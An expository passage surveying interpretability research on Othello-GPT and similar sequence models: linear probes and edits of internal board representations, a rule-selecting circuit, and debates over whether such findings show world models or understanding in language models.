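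A freely chosen rotation of 512-dimensional space can align even unrelated vectors fairly well, so the relevant comparison is with shuffled probes, which reached 0.68 after rotation. The evidence for Iago is stronger. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to the activations of all layers together, then applied it to the network's activations on new Classic games. Applying it at any layer except the last made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, so the network had learned the same board representation for both vocabularies, up to a rotation.

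They also used the probe for one game to edit the board of the other. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even for DelFlank, where the unrotated directions are only moderately similar. So the network does not keep a separate board for each game.

### Where the two games disagree

When the same moves fit both Classic and NoMidFlip but produce different discs, the best prediction is a weighted average of the legal moves in the two games. The network therefore needs both boards rather than a single shared one. Chawla and colleagues found that the more often the two games' rules produce different discs on a square, the more the directions for that square differ between the games. After block 7, how often the discs differed explained 95% of the variation in the directions' similarity. Directions for "empty" were nearly identical, since an occupied square stays occupied in both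 games.

To see how the network chooses between the games, they trained a probe for the probability that a move list came from Classic. The main components were the MLP of block 3, one attention head in block 4 and the MLP of block 4. Zeroing the output of the block 3 MLP lowered the probe's margin for the correct game by 3.97. Zeroing the attention head lowered it by 1.77, while no other head in block 4 changed it by more than 0.17. The block 3 MLP writes almost only to squares where the two rules give different results.

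Chawla and colleagues tested this circuit on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Before any move had shown which game was being played, Classic's share of the probability on such moves was 0.48. Pushing the circuit's activations towards Classic raised the share to 0.68, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Doing the same to another head in block 4 had no effect. The circuit therefore controls which rules the model follows, though its effect is much more complete towards NoMidFlip than towards Classic.

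Switching the circuit off barely affected ordinary performance. The probability on legal moves fell from 99.9% to 96.4%, while the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. Removing a mechanism that matters in only a few positions would hardly change an average over all of them.

Classic and DelFlank gave a different result. When moves are random, the probability of game *g* after the moves *s* is

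$$P(g\mid s)\propto P(g)\prod_k \frac{1}{|V(s_{<k},g)|},$$

where $|V(s_{<k},g)|$ is the number of legal moves in that game at step *k*. DelFlank usually offers more of them. If it offered twice as many at each of ten steps, a list that fits both games would be about 1,000 times more likely to come from Classic. By Chawla and colleagues' estimate, of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still fit Classic at move 5, 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12.

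On these rare move lists, the network largely stops tracking the DelFlank board. After block 4, the Classic probe was right on about 99% of squares and the DelFlank probe on only 67%, although the DelFlank probe is highly accurate in typical DelFlank games. Adding a "DelFlank" direction after block 4 had no effect. Adding it after block 1 moved the predictions towards DelFlank and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, so the network selects one game early and then computes mainly that game's board.

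This is the clearest case of coverage shaping an internal board, because the same network was trained on 20 million DelFlank games and represents the DelFlank board well wherever those games made that useful. However, the two variants also change the board differently, and Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, always with equal shares of the two games. Adding many more DelFlank games that also fit Classic would test the explanation directly. If coverage is the cause, the second board should reappear on those move lists.

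## What Othello-GPT shows about whether language models understand

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT to test the claim that sequence prediction yields only surface statistics, a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process behind the sequence. They cite Bender and Koller (2020) for philosophical arguments that such training is inherently limited, and Merrill and colleagues (2021) for mathematical ones. In a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell (2025) in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, researchers in natural language processing split almost 50–50 on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

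### Which claim the experiment refutes

Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient describes the opposing view as a combination of two ideas: that models trained to guess the next word cannot learn what language means, and that they perform well only because they have memorised surface statistics. These ideas contain several claims of different strength, and Othello-GPT bears on only some of them:

| Claim | Evidence from Othello-GPT |
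|---|---|
| A sequence model can only repeat sequences from its training data. | False. The network predicts legal moves in the quarter of the game tree that its training set left out. |
| Training on prediction alone cannot lead a network to represent the hidden state of the process behind the data and use it. | False. Probes find the board, and editing it changes the predicted moves. |
| Large language models owe most of their success to surface statistics. | Not tested. |
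| Training on text alone cannot teach a model what words mean. | Not tested. |

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that prediction alone cannot produce a working internal board, even if the network is small and the game is simple. Results from a network trained on Othello cannot establish how much large language models rely on surface statistics, because that depends on the particular model.

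The contrast between statistics and world models is also less sharp than it sounds, because the board is itself a function of the moves. In random games, the probability of the next move depends only on the current board $B_t$, seen from the side of the player to move:

$$P(\text{next move}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=P(\text{next move}\mid B_t).$$

Kenneth Li calls the board a sufficient statistic of the moves. The board reduces a vast number of move lists to a much smaller number of positions, and the same rule for legal moves applies to all of them, so it is not a surface statistic.

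The essay argues through a parable that Wattenberg suggested. Two friends call out their moves as they play Othello, and a crow outside the window starts calling out legal moves too. The friends find a grid of two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, and it matches their board. When one friend rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Kenneth Li concludes that the crow has formed a model of the game that people can interpret and control, but he explicitly declines to say whether it understands what it hears.

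The parable somewhat overstated the evidence available at the time. Anybody can see seeds on a windowsill, but in 2022 researchers could recover the board only with nonlinear probes, which might have computed part of the board state themselves. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that the original result did not impress her for this reason, though it impressed the AI researchers Chris Olah and Andrew Ng. She changed her mind after Nanda's linear probes succeeded and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the new result.

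### Applying a definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg defined "world model" in 2025 because they had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people disagreed about. Their definition concerns a network's internal state, not its performance, so a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly from a look-up table has no world model. To have one, a network must represent the current state of the world, but it need not simulate the results of actions.

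The definition's split of the network around an internal state *Z*, $f=f_2\circ f_1$, applies to Othello-GPT as follows:

| Symbol | General meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The world | A game in progress |
| α | How the world produces data | Writing down the moves |
| *X* | Input | The list of moves |
| *Z* | Internal state | The residual stream at all positions after some block |
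| *Y* | Output | Scores for the 60 possible moves |
| *M* | The world model | 64 squares, each mine, theirs or empty |
| $\varphi_1$ | Simplified view of the world | Looking at the board from the mover's side |
| *g* | Map from *Z* to *M* | The linear probe |

The network contains the world model *M* if

$$\varphi_1=g\circ f_1\circ\alpha.$$

In other words, looking at the board must give the same result as writing down the moves, running the first blocks of the network and applying the probe. Both $\varphi_1$ and *g* must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance, since an unrestricted *g* could compute the board itself. Othello-GPT meets this condition to a good approximation, which the definition allows, because linear probes applied after block 5 classify about 99.5% of squares correctly. It would fail if *M* labelled pieces as black or white and *g* had to be linear, so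 whether the condition is met depends on the labels as well as the network.

The definition adds conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no function as simple as *g* can compute it directly from the input. Emptiness fails this test because whether anyone has played on a square is a linear function of the moves. Ownership very probably passes because flips depend on combinations of moves. The best evidence is that Garg's linear classifier got only 80% of squares right, even though its input included who had placed each disc. That input was a summary of the moves, however, not the full list.

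Writing out a full list of 59 moves, with 60 possible tokens for each, takes 3,540 numbers, while the residual stream at one position has 512. A linear function of the list would therefore have many more weights than the probe. For such cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function and testing whether a probe can still recover the model. An untrained network can serve as the random function, but the published control with relative labels did worse than a constant guess and needs repeating.

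A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output. If one could, the task itself would force the network to represent the world model. An ideal prediction for random games shows only which moves are legal. With 60 squares, there are at most 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, sets of legal moves, but Othello has roughly 10<sup>28</sup> positions. On average, at least ten billion positions share each set, so no function of the legal moves can recover the board. The real network's scores differ slightly between legal moves, and these differences could contain more information, which a linear probe on the 60 scores would measure.

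To be *causal*, the model must determine some aspect *A* of the output. If *h* extracts that aspect from the output, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ such that

$$h\circ f_2=\varphi_2\circ g.$$

Here *A* is the set of moves that the network treats as legal, and $\varphi_2$ is the rule for legal moves. The edits are strong evidence for this condition because changing the board that the probe reads changes the predicted moves as the rule requires. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also recommend testing the equation on internal states that no real input produces, which the edits to unreachable boards had done three years before the definition appeared.

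The stronger condition, that *M* be *causally complete*, requires $f_2=\varphi_2\circ g$. This is plausible but not established. The task allows it, because the relative board contains everything that an ideal predictor of random moves needs, including whose turn it is. The edits that overwrite the whole vector at the last move come close to showing that the condition holds, but they reduce accuracy somewhat and leave the vectors at earlier moves unchanged.

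A world model is *local* if it applies to only some states of the world. Othello-GPT's board representation covers the whole game but is less accurate near the end. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also advise against asking whether a network "understands" its input, because they expect the question to cause misunderstandings.

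### Mitchell's stricter standard

Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation is causal and relevant to its task, but she thinks a world model should also be abstract, or compressed, and "algorithmically efficient", meaning that it takes little work to use. She considers both qualities unproven in Othello-GPT. Much of her disagreement with Kenneth Li is therefore about what "world model" should mean, and the same experimental results can meet one definition and not the other.

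Her first essay uses a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table contains fixed answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. A simulator can also predict what would happen if the sun were heavier.

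Othello-GPT clearly does more than a look-up table. It can follow a game through any legal move, so it resembles an orrery, a mechanical model that tracks the positions of the planets. Researchers can also get answers to some counterfactual questions by flipping a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, but the change lasts only for the next prediction, and the network cannot set up such questions itself.

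Mitchell, however, compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles on top of circles. She relies on the bag-of-heuristics thesis and doubts that a collection of local rules is abstract or easy to use. For example, she notes that the network could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

The doubt about ease of use applies mainly to how the network computes the board, which may involve untidy rules of thumb. Once computed, the board is easy to use, because a neuron in the next block can recover the state of any square with a weighted sum.

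The 10×10 board test is hard to interpret because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so even a network that had learned the rules perfectly could not play on them. A fairer test would keep the 60 tokens and change something that a person who knew the rules could handle at once, such as the colours of the four starting discs. Mitchell would be right if the network had to learn the new game almost from the beginning, but if it needed only a few games to adapt, its rules would be more abstract than she supposes.

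### Whether the network uses the board for new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* starts from the premise that a network with a world model should rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples. The researchers pretrained five kinds of network, including a 12-block transformer, on 20 million Othello games. They then created 100 small datasets. In each one, they randomly labeled every board 0 or 1, so move lists that led to the same board had the same label. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each network on 100 examples from each dataset and recorded its predictions for other move lists.

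Because the labels are random, there is no correct answer for a new board. The test instead looks at which lists the network treats alike. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is its prediction for the list *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, the two scores are, before rescaling,

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\text{same board}\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\text{different boards}\big).$$

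The first measures whether the network respects boards, and the second measures whether it distinguishes them. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative. The lists came from 210 openings that used the same ten squares in different orders, so a network could not identify the final board by checking which squares were occupied.

The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. To check, they split D-IB into pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones:

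| Pretrained network | R-IB | D-IB | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. The researchers conclude that the networks generalise towards sets of legal moves rather than towards the board. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the networks still distinguished many boards that had the same legal moves. They scored about 0.5 on such pairs, whereas a network that generalised only by legal moves would score 0.

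Boards with the same legal moves also tend to have more discs in common. A network that represented every square correctly and gave similar outputs for similar boards would therefore produce the same pattern. Comparing pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs would distinguish the two explanations.

A related problem is that random labels favor networks that treat boards differing by one disc as unrelated, whereas most useful facts about a position, such as who has more discs, rarely change with a single disc. A transformer that had not been trained on Othello scored 0.71 on R-IB and 0.84 on D-IB, at least as well as the pretrained one. The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. The pretrained transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB with 10 examples, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500.

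Pretraining clearly helped in a more natural test from the same paper. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. With pretraining, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first task, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. The other four networks also improved on all three. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the networks information about the discs that they could use for other tasks.

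The paper says that networks with better scores on the random-label test were also more accurate on the new tasks, but in its published results they were less accurate. It summarizes the random-label scores as the ratio of R-IB to 1 − D-IB, and reports correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy, without their signs. Recomputing them from the published scores of all ten networks, pretrained and untrained, gives almost exactly these sizes, but all three are negative. An untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this, though the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. The random-label scores are therefore poor evidence about whether a network can use its knowledge of the board.

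The paper's main example comes from physics and is more convincing. A transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, which shows that the procedure can find the law. Predicting a sequence very well does not guarantee that a network has learned the quantities a scientist would use to explain it.

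### A faithful map with wrong turns

Even clear failures of behaviour may not show that a network's internal model is wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined a network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The street map that Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed from the network's moves looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the true map.

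Beckmann and colleagues found a separate direction inside their network, TaxiGPT, for each of 4,516 intersections. From these directions, they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections tested. They then changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection one move from its destination. For 94% of intersections, in more than half of the trials, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board comes from the same combination of reading and editing.

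The network made illegal turns mainly because its internal signal for its position became unreliable. The directions that represent intersections overlap, because 90% of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network can act as if it were at a different one. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

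They also looked at the compression test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network represented the same, correct intersection after both routes, but it still failed the test on 94 of the pairs because it made errors later, during the long continuations. Failing this test therefore does not prove that a network represents the place differently after each route.

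A network can behave badly even if its map is faithful. But there is direct evidence that the championship model, which scored zero on the same test in Othello, represents the board poorly, since probes misread about six squares per board. The map was also poor in a taxi network trained on the shortest routes instead of random ones. Only 12.7% of its intersections met the 90% standard, and it failed almost every ride with forced detours.

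Beckmann and colleagues offer another interpretation of the grouping by legal moves. They sorted TaxiGPT's intersections into 104 groups with the same legal turns, and 91% of the intersections had directions closest to their own group's average. They call this affordance packing, and argue that it makes the network more robust, because mistaking one intersection for another does little harm if the same turns are legal at both. The network can still distinguish the intersections, so a network that treats two states alike after a little fine-tuning may still represent them separately.

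The defence has limits. Reinforcing the correct position raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so either the correction was imperfect or something else also goes wrong. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT packs boards this way, and packing is less necessary there because the board's 64 squares require at most 128 directions in a space of 512 dimensions.

### Kinds of understanding

Philosophers have tried to say what it would imply about understanding if Othello-GPT really represents the board. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and principled understanding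 connects many facts through a rule. They credit Othello-GPT with a dynamic form of state-of-the-world understanding because it updates its board as the game goes on.

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection based on climate models. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, but an expert can find jet streams in its calculations, and nobody would say that the model understands them. The same could be true of a board that researchers find in a network. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board, the arrangement of the probe directions resembles the board, and changing the representation changes the network's moves.

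These answers do not fully separate the two cases. A jet stream is a band of fast wind, so a simple function of the climate model's wind speeds could locate it, and changing those winds would change the predicted weather. The resemblance to the board is even weaker evidence, because correlations between neighbouring squares can produce some of it. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this problem but did not test whether the network uses the board-like arrangement.

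Requiring a world model to be learned does more to distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model. Programmers built the winds into the climate model, and the jet streams follow from them. Othello-GPT was given only tokens. No simple function of those tokens gives the owner of each disc, so training had to produce the computation that does. This is a real difference between the two systems, though whether Othello-GPT's learned computation counts as understanding still depends on one's theory of understanding.

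Principled understanding would require a compact, general method as well as an accurate board. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to zero after 112. It first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general method that treats each number as an angle and adds the angles, which let it solve sums it had never seen. Nobody has found a comparably compact method behind Othello-GPT's board. The detectors for legal moves come closer, because a short program could list them all, but the network implements them as many separate neurons.

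Beckmann and Queloz say this mixture is typical of language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and vary greatly in quality, from memorised text to general procedures. In their view, whether a model understands has no single answer, because one mechanism may embody understanding while another that contributes to the same output does not. In one case they report, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can override it.

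Beckmann and Queloz's position fits the evidence from Othello-GPT better than a plain yes or no to whether language models understand. It also makes the word "understand" less useful for predicting behaviour. People who understand a principle can usually set aside a rule of thumb that conflicts with it, and they see no comparable control in language models. Finding a good mechanism in a model therefore does not show that the model will use it in the next case.

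### From Othello to language

Beckmann and Queloz call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment and warn against extrapolating from it. Othello differs from language in several ways, some of which weaken the case for extrapolating more than others.

Othello is closed, deterministic and fully observed, so the list of moves fixes the colour of every disc, and nothing outside the board affects which moves are legal. A text leaves most of the world it describes unspecified. "She put the cup on the table" could describe many different rooms, and the words that follow also depend on the writer's purpose. A language model can at best represent what such a sentence implies and how likely the alternatives are, because the sentence does not determine the state of the world. Kenneth Li acknowledges that researchers know only a small fraction of the world model they would look for in a real language model.

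Language models also differ from Othello-GPT in their training data. Random games cover Othello's possibilities evenly, but ordinary text is more like the championship games, because people write for a purpose and repeat themselves. This difference favours the sceptics, although the chess network trained on 16 million human games did develop an accurate representation of the board. It is still unclear how a network trained on human text behaves in situations that people rarely write about.

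Othello-GPT also has only one task. It can devote all its weights to a single board, and training rewards it for getting the relevant discs right in every prediction. A language model has to represent a great many subjects in the same vectors. When many representations share a small space, they can interfere with each other. TaxiGPT's map is accurate, for example, but interference sometimes makes the network use the wrong part of it. However, a large language model has far more capacity, and most texts involve only a few subjects at once.

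Each token in Othello-GPT's input names one square, and no two tokens name the same square. The network therefore never has to work out which of several meanings a word has, or recognize that different expressions refer to the same thing, as a language model must. For this reason, Othello-GPT offers no evidence about what Beckmann and Queloz call conceptual understanding. For evidence of that, they cite a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different descriptions, languages and images. When researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

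The widest gap concerns reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. Suppose two people played a game with the rules of Othello, but with red and green lamps instead of discs. Their games would produce the same lists of tokens, and training on them would produce the same network. So nothing inside the network could make its representations about discs rather than lamps. This matters little in a game, because the rules define a disc entirely by what it does. But the word "rain" also stands for something outside language, and a critic can accept every result about Othello-GPT and still deny that a network trained on text alone could grasp what the word stands for.

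Some philosophers think training can supply part of what is missing. Beckmann and Queloz describe Mollo and Millière's argument that training selects a network's internal states for their effects, and so gives them the function of representing something. On this view, Othello-GPT makes a genuine mistake when it represents a disc on D4 as "theirs" and the disc is "mine", because training shaped that representation to track ownership. This explains how an internal state can be right or wrong, but it does not obviously explain how the state could be about discs in particular, since the same training history would fit the lamps.

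Othello-GPT thus removes one argument against understanding in language models, that their training objective rules it out, but it provides little evidence that they have it. That evidence has to come from studies of language models themselves. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) describes one such study, which found that language models distinguish internally between commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. The distinction between improbable and impossible events is especially relevant, because a model that only tracked how often words occur together might fail to separate them if both were equally rare in text. A test similar to flipping a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board state would change how the model classifies one event, then check whether its account of what happens next changes to match.
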